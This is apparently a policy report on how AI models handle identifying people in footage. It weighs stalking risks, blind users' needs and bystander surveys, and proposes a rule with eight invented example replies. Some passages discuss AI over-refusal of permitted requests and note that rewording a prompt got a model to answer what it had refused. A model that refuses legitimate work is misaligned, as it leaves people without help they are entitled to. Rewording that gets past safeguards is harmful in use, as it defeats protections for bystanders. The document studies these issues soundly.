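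On 29 October, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote to Meta again, this time about the glasses in general, calling them "tailor-made for invading the privacy of its users and bystanders". They asked what safety testing Meta had done before the launch, how it had judged the privacy risks and which safeguards are in place now (Yildirim, 2026, *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*). They gave the company until 25 November to answer (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). Google's glasses, by contrast, are meant to redact bystanders' faces.

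### Does refusing achieve anything?

Some people argue that an assistant's refusal inconveniences honest users without stopping stalkers, who can get the same answer elsewhere. PimEyes sells face search, people-search sites sell addresses, and if one AI model refuses, a user can try another or download an open one.

The survey evidence gives this argument some support. Stalkers already manage with telephones and social media, and many are persistent. Nearly a third of traditional stalking victims said the offender had waited for them at home, work, school or another place. People that persistent can probably find a tool with fewer restrictions, or buy the information they need, as Youens did.

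The reply is that the money, skill and time needed to identify someone stop many less determined people, and research on other crimes supports this. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder to commit, such as better locks and surveillance. They found signs that crime had moved to another place, time, target or method in 26% of 574 cases, and that the benefits had spread beyond the original target in 27%. However, few of these measures concerned stalking, and a burglar who finds one house locked has less reason to persist than a man fixated on one woman.

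Two recent products suggest that misuse may grow when an existing technology becomes easier to get. GPS trackers had been on sale for years when Apple released the AirTag, a cheap tag for finding lost keys, in 2021. Within a year, the news site Motherboard had obtained 150 reports mentioning AirTags from eight American police departments. In 50 of them, women had called the police because their phones warned that an unfamiliar tag was travelling with them. Some of the offenders would no doubt have used another tracker, and the warnings made AirTags easier to detect. Software for making fake nude pictures had also existed for years before Grok began to produce them on request inside X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate then estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. It seems unlikely that most of the people who requested them would otherwise have looked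 for a specialised app.

Alternatives also differ in how much they expose the offender. A stalker who questions the victim's sister may alert the victim, and one who pays a search service leaves a payment record. A general assistant that is already on his phone, costs nothing extra and does not disclose the search would remove both risks.

No study appears to have tracked what people do after an assistant refuses to identify someone. Indirect evidence suggests that refusal protects a stranger from someone acting on impulse much better than it protects a woman from a determined former husband. Refusing to read out a caption that the user can already see prevents nothing, so the argument that the information is available elsewhere is strong in that case. It is weaker when the assistant would turn a face into a name, an employer and an address in one reply, because many people would not do that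 work themselves.

### When the victim is the one asking

A person who is being followed may badly need to know who is doing it. In the United States, 14% of stalking victims, nearly half a million people a year, could not identify their relationship to the stalker. Among victims stalked only through technology, the share was 26%. Police are often not much help, or victims don't expect them to be. Only 29% of victims reported the stalking, and a third of those who didn't thought the police could do nothing.

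The British government has accepted that victims of online stalking have a claim to know who their stalker is, and in December 2024 it announced guidance on telling them. The actor Nicola Thorp had campaigned for the change after a man harassed her from 27 anonymous accounts. Under this approach, the police use their own powers to identify the stalker and then tell the victim, who doesn't have to rely on a guess from a photograph.

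Some of what a stalking victim needs from footage does not require a name. Police in England and Wales record stalking only when the conduct covers at least two occasions, according to the Office for National Statistics. A woman with a doorbell camera could therefore benefit from knowing whether the man outside on Tuesday was also there on Friday, with the date and time of each clip. If a court has already made an order against a known man, she needs to confirm that he is the person on her path. Software can do both tasks tolerably well on one camera over a short period, though a change of clothes or a poor view of the face makes a mistake more likely.

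A name from face search could also help a woman who has filmed a man following her, especially if the police have done nothing. But it could lead her to accuse someone who only resembles him, or to approach someone dangerous. A woman's former partner can also send a video of her new front door, claim that a stranger keeps following him, and ask the assistant to find out where she goes.

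## What blind users, bystanders and the public say they want

Blind people often ask an assistant about faces to learn what sighted people nearby can see. Surveys suggest that most bystanders accept this, particularly when they know the person asking. People disagree mainly about facial expressions, recording without notice, and being named to strangers.

### The Be My AI pilot

Be My Eyes, a service that connects blind people with sighted volunteers by video, began testing an AI alternative called Be My AI in March 2023. The user took a photograph and GPT-4V described it. The pilot grew from nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers to 16,000 by September, when they requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI reported that testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of the visible features of people they met, people in social media posts and themselves.

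During the pilot, OpenAI's system sometimes blurred faces or left them out of descriptions for privacy reasons. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) says users were frustrated that they couldn't check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. Be My Eyes stressed that it was asking only for descriptions, because identifying people raised legal questions that would take longer to resolve.

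Redmond, writing for the Irish sight-loss charity Vision Ireland, recalls furious arguments in Facebook groups after the blurring began. He thought the privacy concerns had some basis. The app had described someone's hair as messy, and it once gave him a person's name without being asked. He concluded that it recognised faces, although the name could also have come from a caption or the setting.

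OpenAI planned to let Be My AI describe faces without naming anyone, and hoped eventually to find a way for blind users to identify people too. According to Be My Eyes' help page, *Using Be My AI*, the app now describes pictures with faces in them but does not identify people or give detailed information about them. Users in Illinois get no descriptions of faces because Be My Eyes wants to avoid a costly lawsuit, although it believes that descriptions comply with the state's 2008 biometric law. Parts of the page may be out of date, since it describes that law as 15 years old.

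The pilot is good evidence that some blind people badly want descriptions of faces. It doesn't show how many do, because the testers volunteered and OpenAI did not publish the share of requests that were about people.

### What blind users ask to know

Other research suggests that naming people is a fairly low priority. For *What do Blind and Low-Vision People Really Want from Assistive Smart Devices?*, Gamage, Do and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 blind and low-vision people. Reading text appeared most often among the five tasks participants most wanted help with, and detecting obstacles was most often the first choice. Recognising people ranked lower, but it mattered a great deal to some participants. One woman wanted glasses that would learn the names of people she met and tell her whether the person addressing her was someone she knew.

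For *Shared Privacy Concerns of the Visually Impaired and Sighted Bystanders*, Akter, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) surveyed 128 visually impaired Americans about glasses that describe people at a social gathering. On a five-point scale of usefulness, respondents rated information about behaviour, such as whether someone was free to talk, at 3.8 and physical attributes, such as age and height, at 2.7. They found weight and ethnicity the least useful and were also the least comfortable receiving them, partly because they considered it rude to ask.

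In *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (Lee, Sato and colleagues, 2020), ten blind people tried a working pair of camera glasses in a corridor. They most wanted to know how far away a passer-by was, where the person was and which way the person was facing. One participant explained that people now talk on their phones as they walk, so a blind person can't tell who is being spoken to. Another greeted a woman as "sir" because the glasses got her gender wrong.

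These studies show little demand for strangers' names. But they were small or relied on volunteers, and most predate assistants that can hold a conversation about live video.

### What bystanders object to

Bystanders are somewhat more willing to share information about themselves with a blind person than with a sighted one. In *Up to a Limit?* (Ahmed, Kapadia and colleagues, 2018), one blind and one sighted researcher wore a Microsoft headset around two workplaces, and the team surveyed people who noticed it. In the 61 usable responses, bystanders rated how upset they would be if the wearer received various facts about them, from 1 (indifferent) to 5 (very upset). The average was 2.1 for a blind wearer and 2.5 for a sighted one. People minded least about sharing their names and much more about sharing contact details such as phone numbers.

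In nine follow-up interviews, almost everyone said that a blind colleague should not receive extra privileges. One man worried that a sighted person might pick up the device and use it. Several said they would share more with someone they had already talked to.

Akter and colleagues also surveyed 136 sighted people, so their results and those of Lee and colleagues allow a rough comparison of what the two groups want.

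| Information | Blind and low-vision people | Sighted people |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Usefulness 3.6 out of 5 | Reasonableness 4.4 out of 5 |
| Whether someone is looking at the user | Comfort 4.3 out of 5 | Comfort 3.7 out of 5; about 30% in Lee and colleagues' study objected to detecting head direction |
| Facial expression | Usefulness 3.5 out of 5 | Reasonableness 2.9 out of 5; 48% of Lee and colleagues' online group objected |
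| Age and ethnicity | Among the less useful facts | Among the three features people most often wanted left out |

An assistant could leave age and ethnicity out of its usual descriptions and disappoint few people in either group. Expressions are harder to leave out, because a blind person may want to know whether someone looks upset before asking them for help. Both groups also feared that the software would describe people wrongly.

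Bystanders answer differently when they know about a camera and what it can do, though knowing doesn't always reassure them. Lee and colleagues showed online participants a video of a blind person wearing either a bulky camera or camera glasses. 16% found the camera in the glasses easy to notice, compared with 87% for the bulky one, and those who saw the glasses were more uncomfortable about being recorded. After a second video explained what the software could detect, participants became less willing to let just anyone use such a device. A recording light shows people that a camera is on, but not that software is estimating their age.

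The largest of these studies, *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses in China about six everyday scenes. Bystanders worried most about strangers recording in a gym (5.5 on a seven-point scale) or a hospital (5.3). Wearers thought recording was reasonable in all six scenes. The two groups differed most over consent before recording and control over sharing. Depending on the scene, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would react defensively, most often by avoiding the camera.

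Consent is also difficult when the person filmed depends on the camera's owner. Bernd and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 American childcare workers about cameras in their employers' homes. The workers' views often depended on how the employer used the recordings, and many of them had little power to set conditions. An assistant that helps a parent review the footage can't tell whether the nanny agreed freely.

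Blind people are bystanders too, and a recording light doesn't help someone who can't see it. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* examines blind people's views on being around other people's cameras, and the principle in its title supports audible notice as much as it supports describing faces. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 72% of bystanders and 59% of wearers favoured a sound alert.

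### Police, shops and strangers

Public support for face recognition depends heavily on who uses it and why. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 American adults, 46% thought widespread police use would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. Most (78%) expected it to help police find missing people, but 69% also expected police to be able to track everyone's location with it.

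People are less supportive of companies using face recognition than of police using it. A 2019 Pew survey found that 56% of Americans trusted the police to use it responsibly, compared with 36% for technology companies and 18% for advertisers. In Britain, a 2019 Ada Lovelace Institute survey of 4,109 adults found 70% support for police use in criminal investigations, while 77% were uncomfortable with shops using the technology to track customers. The survey question about shops didn't measure support for searching for one thief, which might be more popular.

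National averages hide differences between ethnic groups in how people view police use of face recognition. In Pew's 2019 survey, 61% of white Americans trusted the police with the technology, compared with 43% of Black Americans. A British survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes found that 39% of the public were concerned about its use in policing, compared with 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents. These worries are reasonable, given that Black people appear most often among the known wrongful arrests involving face recognition.

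Kostka and colleagues (2021) found that 67% of internet users in China accepted face recognition, compared with 50% in the United Kingdom, 48% in the United States and 38% in Germany. Some of the gap may reflect how freely people felt they could answer.

Pollsters have asked much less about private individuals who want to learn a stranger's name. In Lee and colleagues' online study, which comes closest, more than half of participants objected to being recognised by a blind user they did not know, and just over 30% accepted it. Fewer people would probably accept being recognised by a sighted user.

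### The argument from equality

Sighted people learn a lot about others by looking, and disability advocates argue that blind people should have the same information. A rule that keeps faces out of descriptions protects bystanders by withholding information from people who already have less access to their surroundings. Christiane Möller, the lawyer for Germany's association of blind and partially sighted people, told Koever (2026), in *Meta hat kein Blinden-Hilfsmittel entwickelt*, that camera glasses can greatly increase independence, though she has chosen not to own a pair. She called it a dilemma that blind people may have to give up their own privacy to gain that independence.

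A bystander can reply that a person who glances at someone on a train usually forgets the face, while a camera may send it to a company that keeps it. Bystanders also can't easily tell whether the wearer is blind. German reporting on the same glasses describes men using them to film women secretly, and some pubs and swimming pools have banned the glasses. Such bans deprive blind customers of a useful aid because of other people's misuse.

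The equality argument is strong for descriptions and for recognising friends, since a sighted person does both at a glance. It also supports naming a president in a news photograph. It is much weaker for naming a stranger, because a sighted person doesn't know the stranger's name either. Ahmed and colleagues distinguish equality from *equity*, meaning extra information that helps a blind person overcome other barriers. A blind woman who fears that someone is following her might need to know that the same man has been behind her for ten minutes, which a sighted woman could check by turning round. The assistant would only need to recognise him as the same man, without naming him.

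### Recognising only people who enrol

One compromise with broad support is to let a blind user's assistant recognise people who have agreed to join that user's gallery, and to call everyone else unknown. More than 85% of online participants in Lee and colleagues' study would accept being recognised by a blind user they knew. The blind participants were willing to supply photographs of people they knew if those people agreed.

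*Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera* (2021) reports what blind participants would do with such a gallery. One wanted to greet friends by name before they spoke, and another wanted to find a particular person in a group. A third remembered a convention where rooms full of blind people didn't know who else was there, and suggested that attendees could all exchange photographs.

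Facebook let users choose to be named in the automatic picture descriptions that blind people hear, until it shut down the face-recognition system behind the feature in November 2021. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) points out that names are useful mainly when the listener knows the people, so naming suits photos of friends. It also warns that someone might feel pushed to opt in to avoid a worse description, such as a guess at their race or gender.

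The gallery also has to work in a crowd. If a user with 50 enrolled friends walks past 200 strangers at a false match rate of one in a thousand, each stranger has a 1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9% chance of matching someone, so the glasses would wrongly announce a friend about ten times. At one in a million, they would make about one false announcement in a hundred such walks. The stricter setting would miss more friends, but those friends could still greet the user themselves.

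In Europe, the glasses would have the same legal problem as the hotel that looks for its VIPs, because they measure every passing face. Processing the faces on the device and immediately deleting those that don't match would reduce the risk to strangers, but their consent might still be necessary.

Consent can also go out of date. A woman who enrolled with her partner needs to be able to withdraw after she leaves him, without asking him to delete her data. Her agreement therefore has to come from her own phone or account, since a photograph he supplies doesn't prove she agreed. Consent should also cover only the purpose it was given for. A friend who wants to be greeted at a party has not agreed to a search of three months of doorbell clips. Having met the wearer isn't consent either, although Meta's NameTag feature seemed to require nothing more.

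### How far to trust the answers

Small changes to a survey question can change the answers a lot. When Wang and colleagues asked bystanders whether recording lights were adequate, 41% said yes. Only 6% thought the light was enough by itself when the survey offered other kinds of notice to choose from. Akter and colleagues, however, tried three versions of their questions on 60 people each and found no significant difference in the answers.

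Online surveys can also attract bots. In an early round of their bystander survey, Akter and colleagues judged that 211 of 318 responses came from bots, so they tightened their recruitment and added further checks.

Most participants were also imagining a situation they had never been in. Lee and colleagues found that 40 sighted people who had walked past a blind person wearing the glasses were more relaxed than online viewers about one-time use of their image, but more opposed to being recognised by a blind stranger. The in-person group was young and came from a university campus, so experience may not explain the whole difference. Evidence from daily life is also indirect. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a review, notes that one key study relied on wearers' accounts of bystanders and did not measure how often bystanders noticed the camera.

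Surveys can show which descriptions blind people value and whether bystanders understand a warning light, but they can't settle how much risk a majority may impose on a few people. More than 80% of Wang and colleagues' participants had a degree, and three-quarters of Ahmed and colleagues' were men, mostly from technology workplaces. None of these studies specifically recruited people who were hiding from someone. A woman in that position may be happy for blind friends to recognise her but terrified that one particular man could, and she can't express that difference when a question asks only about "a user you know".

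## How the behaviour could be specified

Giving someone's name to one user can be harmless and giving it to another dangerous, so a developer needs a rule that depends on more than whether the assistant can identify the person. The rule could have the assistant name nobody, name only public figures, judge the user's purpose, or judge where the information would go. Two requests show how these rules differ. A man supplies a photograph of his brother and asks whether his brother is the visitor in a clip from his doorbell camera. A violent man uploads a friend's party video and asks where it was filmed, so that he can find the wife who left him.

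### Naming nobody

A ban on naming people is the easiest rule to write and check, and Anthropic and Amazon have chosen it for their general models. It handles both requests badly. The householder gets no help. *MMPB* describes Claude giving "polite refusals rather than simple yes/no answers" when a user introduces someone in one photograph and asks whether that person appears in another. The violent man already has the name, so the ban does not affect his question.

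Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, argued against this kind of caution in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. She wrote that companies rarely count the good uses they lose when fear of the worst case leads them to adopt broad restrictions, which always feel safest. She was discussing image generation, where many of the mistakes do less damage than helping a stalker find someone's home. Her argument is strongest for requests like reading out a caption, where refusing protects nobody.

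### Naming only public figures

Under this rule, the assistant could name a president in a news photograph but not a stranger. Deciding who counts as public is difficult. In a 1987 opinion on the release of FBI records, Judge Starr contrasted an "inconspicuously anonymous next-door neighbor" with an official in high government office. Many people fall between those two, such as a headteacher or a woman whose video went viral last week.

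According to Jang, OpenAI didn't want to judge who was "important enough" when it launched image generation, so it let anyone its models could depict opt out. That works fairly well for generating images, because the user normally types the person's name. But to honour an opt-out when identifying people, the assistant would have to compare every face with a gallery of faces of people who had opted out.

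Fame is also a poor guide to what an answer reveals, since identifying a mayor filmed leaving a clinic could disclose private information about the mayor's health. The rule doesn't cover the party video either, because the man isn't asking for a name.

### Judging the user's purpose

The householder and the violent man differ most in their intentions, but a rule based on purpose fails because harmful requests are rare and easy to disguise.

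Suppose 100,000 people ask an assistant about someone in footage, and 100 of them mean harm. A detector catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 95 malicious requests and 4,995 harmless ones (5% of 99,900), so only 1.9% of the flagged requests are malicious. An assistant that refused every flagged request would refuse about 53 harmless requests for every malicious one, and would still answer five malicious requests.

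Even if a better detector wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless requests, only 8.7% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in a thousand harmless requests.

Even the 95% is generous, because the detector has only the clip and the user's request to work from, and a stalker can choose how to word the request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how much wording matters. When they asked OpenAI's o3 model how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, it answered in full if the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a blunter prompt asked for the same information.

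Detecting intent would also solve only part of the problem. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) revisited prompts with both good and bad uses that models had answered unsafely, and had each model choose what kind of answer the prompt called for. In some cases the model chose an unrestricted answer, so it had missed the risk. In others it recognised that it should limit its answer but had not done so when it originally answered the prompt.

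A stated purpose can still be a reason to refuse. Under the policy that Yuan and colleagues describe, a model should decline when a user clearly expresses an intent to harm, even if it would otherwise give the information. If the violent man writes that his wife moved away to escape him, the assistant should stop helping him look for her. If he writes that he is worried about her, the assistant should answer as if he had given no reason, because anyone can claim to be worried.

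### Judging the flow of information

Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed a different test, partly because older theories of privacy dealt poorly with watching people in public. Under *contextual integrity*, collecting or sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. Her original version had one set of norms for what people may reveal in a setting and another for where the information may go next. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates the first set with a medical visit, where it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition but not their salary.

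Nissenbaum later combined the two in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), which describes every flow by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the *transmission principle* (the condition under which the information passes). The two test requests look very different when described this way.

| Parameter | Doorbell clip | Party video |
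|---|---|---|
| Subject | The brother | The wife who left |
| Sender | The brother, by ringing and speaking | The friend who filmed |
| Recipient | The householder | The man she left |
| Type of information | Who is at the door | Where she spends her time |
| Transmission principle | A caller announces himself to the household | Guests share a video with friends |

If the visitor is the brother, the assistant tells the householder what the brother was trying to tell him. In the party video, both the recipient and the type of information have changed, and the friend who filmed it probably didn't expect either change.

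The theory also counters the common argument that people in public have nothing to hide. Nissenbaum points out that when a camera replaces a passer-by, people can no longer see who is watching them. In *Privacy in Context* (2007), she compares two kinds of road toll. A collector who takes cash remembers little about each car, but an electronic tag creates a complete and permanent record that many others can consult. Storing every visit makes a doorbell less like the cash collector and more like the tag.

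A new flow of information isn't always wrong. Nissenbaum accepts that her theory is biased towards past practice, and she treats a broken norm as a warning to look more closely at the purposes of the setting. For example, telling a blind woman that the person in front of her is smiling is a new flow, but it helps their conversation.

### Practical obscurity

American law has a related idea about facts that are public but scattered. A CBS correspondent and a press group asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family, whose company Pennsylvania investigators had linked to organised crime. The FBI released the records of three of them after they had died but withheld Charles Medico's. The journalists argued that he had little privacy to lose because arrests and convictions are public events.

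In *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument. The Court saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, archives and police stations across the country and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". It called the protection that comes from records being scattered *practical obscurity*. The ruling interprets a law on government files and does not bind an AI developer, but the reasoning fits stored video well. Anyone on the street can see a neighbour leave for work, but an assistant could use stored video to compile a table of three months of departures, which nobody on the street has.

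The Court also held that disclosure could not depend on who was asking or why, because any neighbour or employer could obtain whatever one requester received. Much the same is true of an assistant's default behaviour, because the recipient is the one parameter of the flow that the assistant usually can't check. The developer therefore has to consider what would happen if anybody received the answer.

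The Court also noted that removing names may not prevent identification. In the Air Force Academy disciplinary summaries it discussed, former colleagues might recognise a cadet from other details. Similarly, if a video blurs a woman's face, most viewers won't know who she is, but her former husband might recognise her by her distinctive coat and limp.

### Why the assistant needs a shorter list

Contextual integrity is hard to apply consistently. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis explains that a judge would have to find a familiar setting that resembles the new one, then weigh any departure from its norms against moral values and the setting's purposes. Reasonable people can disagree at each step, and he expects companies with good lawyers to win most of those arguments. An assistant that applied this test in every conversation would hear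 arguments only from the user.

Models also break privacy norms that they appear to represent internally. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) reports that models' internal states classified privacy norms almost perfectly, yet the models leaked private information in up to 42.5% of scenarios.

The developer can do most of the weighing in advance, so that the model needs to check only a few facts. The U.S. Supreme Court approved this approach for records, holding that a fixed rule for a whole category is appropriate when the balance usually favours the same side. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (2026) similarly separates deciding how much location detail suits an image from keeping the answer to that level.

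### A rule built from observable facts

A workable rule could let the assistant describe anyone and repeat an identity that the user's material plainly states. It would bar the assistant from adding the name, home, workplace, routine or present location of a private person in footage, whether it used a face, a set of clues, a search or a series of guesses. The rule would make exceptions for people acting in a public role, contacts who have enrolled themselves, and specific tasks that the developer has approved for a verified operator.

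Seven factors determine how the rule applies.

| Factor | What the assistant can check | Effect on the reply | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request type | The wording, and how many clips or names it covers | Description is open, as is checking a few of the user's own clips for one person. Naming, locating and compiling movements need an exception. | Operators may narrow it. Nobody may allow ungrounded inferences. |
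| Status of the person | Credits, captions, uniform, what the person is doing | Performers in released work and officials on duty may be named in that role. | Nobody may treat a private person as public. |
| Source of the identity | Caption, user's statement, face or search | Captions can be repeated with their source. A user's label remains the user's claim. Faces and searches add no names to private people. | Operators may add a gallery of people who enrolled themselves. |
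| Sensitivity | Children, homes, clinics, worship, protests | Private people stay unnamed, and public figures are named only for what they do in their public role. | Operators may add settings. Nobody may remove them. |
| Live or recorded | A stream or a dated file | No live naming or locating, except of enrolled contacts. | Nobody, in a general assistant. |
| Available tools | Face search, web search, stored clips | A tool does not widen what the assistant may answer. | Operators may remove tools. Face search needs a verified role. |
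| Operator's role | A credential that the developer has checked | Opens listed tasks, such as redaction or searching a case file. | Only the developer may grant it. |

The last row matters because anyone can write "You are assisting a police department" at the top of a prompt, so that sentence doesn't prove the operator works with the police. An operator with an approved role could connect a separate face-search system that logs each search and returns candidates, but still could not have the assistant name a stranger from its own memory of faces. An operator may also need to be stricter than the default, for example by switching off face comparison for users in Illinois.

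OpenAI similarly divides its specification into hard rules and adjustable defaults, and keeps the hard rules few because they limit so many different users. The fixed part of this specification is short for the same reason. It covers private people's names and movements, live identification, and claims about traits that footage can't support.

### The same test for a face and a van

Working out who someone is from context can be as revealing as matching their face. *SkillRubric* (2026) includes written instructions for an agent that has to identify a person when the picture alone is not enough, and none of the steps requires a face match. The agent collects clues about places, relationships and dates, narrows the possibilities to a few plausible people, and checks one person against all the clues before looking up the requested fact. It must also treat the image as evidence rather than decisive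 proof, which is a good rule for accuracy.

*VeilLens* (2026) focuses on protecting privacy. It has a model score a picture's privacy risk from 0 to 1 and look for weak clues that become revealing together. These clues include vehicles, and homes with no visible address.

For all these methods, the assistant can compare the information the user has before the reply with what they would have after it. If the doorbell visitor's jacket reads "Dan, Hillside Plumbing", reading it aloud adds almost nothing. Searching the company's website for Dan's surname adds a good deal. Finding the one legible frame of a stranger's name badge in three months of video also adds something, because the user would probably never have found it. The assistant should therefore treat that as identification too.

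The specification should also limit guessing, because trying one name after another amounts to identification. Sun and colleagues gave their models a short version of this task, in which they chose from four names for a picture of a face. The assistant should therefore check footage against one named person, and treat a series of such questions as a single attempt to identify someone.

When a user's explanation matters, the assistant can consider what the answer would give someone whose explanation was false, without deciding whether to believe this user. This test is enough to decide several of the harder cases.

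### Eight cases

OpenAI recommends using a few examples close to the point where the right answer changes. The people and titles in these eight examples are invented. When the assistant withholds something it might be able to provide, the reply uses "will not".

A user pauses a film and asks who plays the detective. The assistant replies, "The title card reads *Harbour Lights*, and the cast list credits Ana Ruiz as the detective." Film credits exist to tell viewers who played each role, so it doesn't matter whether the assistant started from the face or the title. Checking the cast list guards against a wrong name suggested by the scene. If the user instead shared a phone clip of the same actor collecting a child from school, the assistant would reply, "I will not identify people in their private lives, but I can describe the scene."

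In a television news clip, a caption names a man at a microphone, and the user asks who the two people on the platform are. The assistant replies, "The caption names the speaker as Councillor Peter Hale. The woman beside him has no caption, and I will not identify her from her face or by searching. I can transcribe what she says, or help you look for the broadcaster's full report, which may introduce her."

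A user uploads digitised family tapes from the 1980s with a labelled photograph of her late grandmother, and asks where her grandmother appears. The assistant replies, "The woman you labelled as your grandmother seems to be in three scenes, at 4:10, 17:32 and 41:05, though I'm less sure about the second because she is turned away. I won't name the other guests, but I can make a still of each one for your relatives to identify." The assistant can't confirm that the woman is dead or that she is the user's grandmother. But if the user were lying, she would learn only where somebody appears in forty-year-old tapes that she already has. The assistant would refuse to run the same search on last week's footage from town webcams, because it could reveal where a living woman is staying.

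A householder's doorbell camera shows someone taking a parcel, and he asks the assistant who the thief is. It could reply, "At 14:06 a person in a grey hooded jacket and white trainers picks up the parcel and walks left towards the road. A white van passes at 14:07, but nothing shows they are connected. I will not try to name this person, because a wrong name could put an innocent neighbour under suspicion. I can save the clearest frames and draft a report for the police and the delivery company." The reply avoids the word "thief" because a neighbour might have taken the parcel in for safekeeping.

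Another user has three months of doorbell clips and asks what time the woman at number 12 usually leaves and comes home. He already knows who she is. The assistant replies, "I won't put together a record of your neighbour's movements. If something specific has happened, such as damage to your car, and you can tell me roughly when, I'll find the clips from that time and blur anyone who wasn't involved." The user gets little of what he asked for because a timetable would destroy the woman's practical obscurity. He may only want to know when to deliver a birthday present, but a burglar or stalker would receive the same timetable. The assistant doesn't ask for his reasons.

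A defence lawyer, whose role the developer has verified, uses a legal service to upload bodycam video and asks the assistant to find and name a witness in a green jacket. The assistant replies, "The man in the green jacket appears at 2:14, 6:40 and 11:03. At 6:41 an officer says 'Marcus', but he may be speaking to the man behind the witness. I will not match the witness's face to a name from memory or a web search. I can prepare the clearest still for your office's approved search system, and draft a request for the officers' notes on witnesses." Because the lawyer's role is verified, the assistant can follow one person through a case file, which it would not do for an anonymous user with a video of a stranger. The assistant also offers her a lawful way to use face search, which has cleared at least one defendant.

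A user sends a clip of a demonstration and asks who is holding the megaphone. The assistant replies, "I won't identify people at this protest or suggest which groups they belong to. I can transcribe the speeches, put the events in order, or blur the faces before you publish the clip." Naming the person would also disclose their political opinion, so an operator can't switch this protection off. If the clip shows one person hitting another, the assistant can prepare a timeline for the police, as it would for a missing parcel.

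In the last case, a woman thinks a man is following her and has filmed him on two evenings on her way home. The assistant could reply, "If he is near you now, go somewhere with other people and call the emergency number. Both clips show a man with a navy jacket and a red-strapped rucksack, on Tuesday at 18:12 and Friday at 18:20. The man's face isn't clear in Friday's clip, so he could be a different person. I won't name him or look for his address. I can put the stills, times and places into a log for the police or a stalking helpline." OpenAI gives similar advice for when someone is lingering outside a user's home. The assistant should tell the user to call the emergency services but should not claim to be contacting them itself.

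This is the riskiest permission among the eight, because a stalker could film a woman twice and tell the same story. He would learn very little from two clips he took himself, but he might instead upload clips other people filmed and say they were his, and the assistant often couldn't tell. Limiting the comparison to a few clips and withholding names and addresses reduces what he can gain but doesn't eliminate the risk.

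### Objections from three sides

Privacy advocates can argue that the rule has a weak basis. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, in *Privacy Nicks*, warn that laws based on social norms lose their force as people get used to being watched. If every doorbell on a street recognises callers, callers may come to expect it, and a theory based on expectations could then be used to justify it. Diamantis's worry about powerful companies is even more serious here than in court, because the developer writes the rule, interprets it and earns money from the operators it approves.

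A fixed list doesn't loosen by itself when habits change, which partly answers the objection. Nissenbaum also judges a practice by the purposes of its setting, so being common would not be enough to make it acceptable. But a developer can rewrite its list at any time, however well the list is worded. The advocates are right that a specification is a weak protection unless someone outside the company can hold the developer to it.

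Investigators object that the rule protects people whose conduct the public should know about. The journalists in the 1989 case had a serious reason for wanting Charles Medico's record, because his company had allegedly won defence contracts through improper dealings with a corrupt congressman. The Court accepted that the public had some interest in the record, but distinguished information about a private citizen from information about "what their government is up to".

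An assistant can use the same distinction. It could help a reporter identify a police officer who strikes someone on video, using the badge number and published staff lists, and leave the bystanders unnamed. It would give less help with investigations of private people. Volunteers who wanted to follow one rioter through hundreds of strangers' videos would have to do it themselves or work with an organisation that has a verified role. This would slow down some good investigations. The main reason to accept the delay is that a consumer assistant would otherwise give the same name to people who have no editor, no training and no intention of checking it.

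Most users who are tired of refusals mean no harm, and an assistant that protects strangers from them can seem insulting. Research on over-refusal partly supports their complaint. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) gives models the harmless instruction "Describe this image" with pictures that contain something harmful or sensitive. It treats a useful answer with a warning as the ideal response and a refusal as useless to the person asking.

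The eight replies are meant to respect that. Most of them answer a large part of the question, and each keeps the refusal to about a sentence, without a lecture. Some honest people still won't get what they wanted. For example, a man might have video of the stranger who returned his wallet and want to thank her. The assistant won't find her name, but it can help him write a notice for the local newsletter, so that she can decide whether to reply.

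## How the behaviour could be trained and audited

A developer that adopts such a rule has to train the model to follow it, then measure how often it still fails. Most published training methods come from work on text or on other kinds of harmful request. They probably also work for requests about people in video, but few researchers have checked.

### From a written rule to a reply

Training usually starts with example dialogues written by people or another model. Each one pairs a request with the reply the rule calls for, such as a parcel clip with a description of the person in the grey jacket. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the developer adjusts the model until it tends to write similar replies. A model that sees too many refusals may learn to refuse almost everything. To prevent that, *MoHoBench* (2025), a test built on visual questions that have no answer, mixed 5,000 refusal examples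 with 5,000 ordinary ones.

Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a request, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The scoring system has often learned from people who compared pairs of replies. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how this can go wrong when the instructions to raters are vague. Some of their raters favoured replies about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Raters comparing replies about a doorbell clip might likewise favour the one that names the person, because it looks more helpful.

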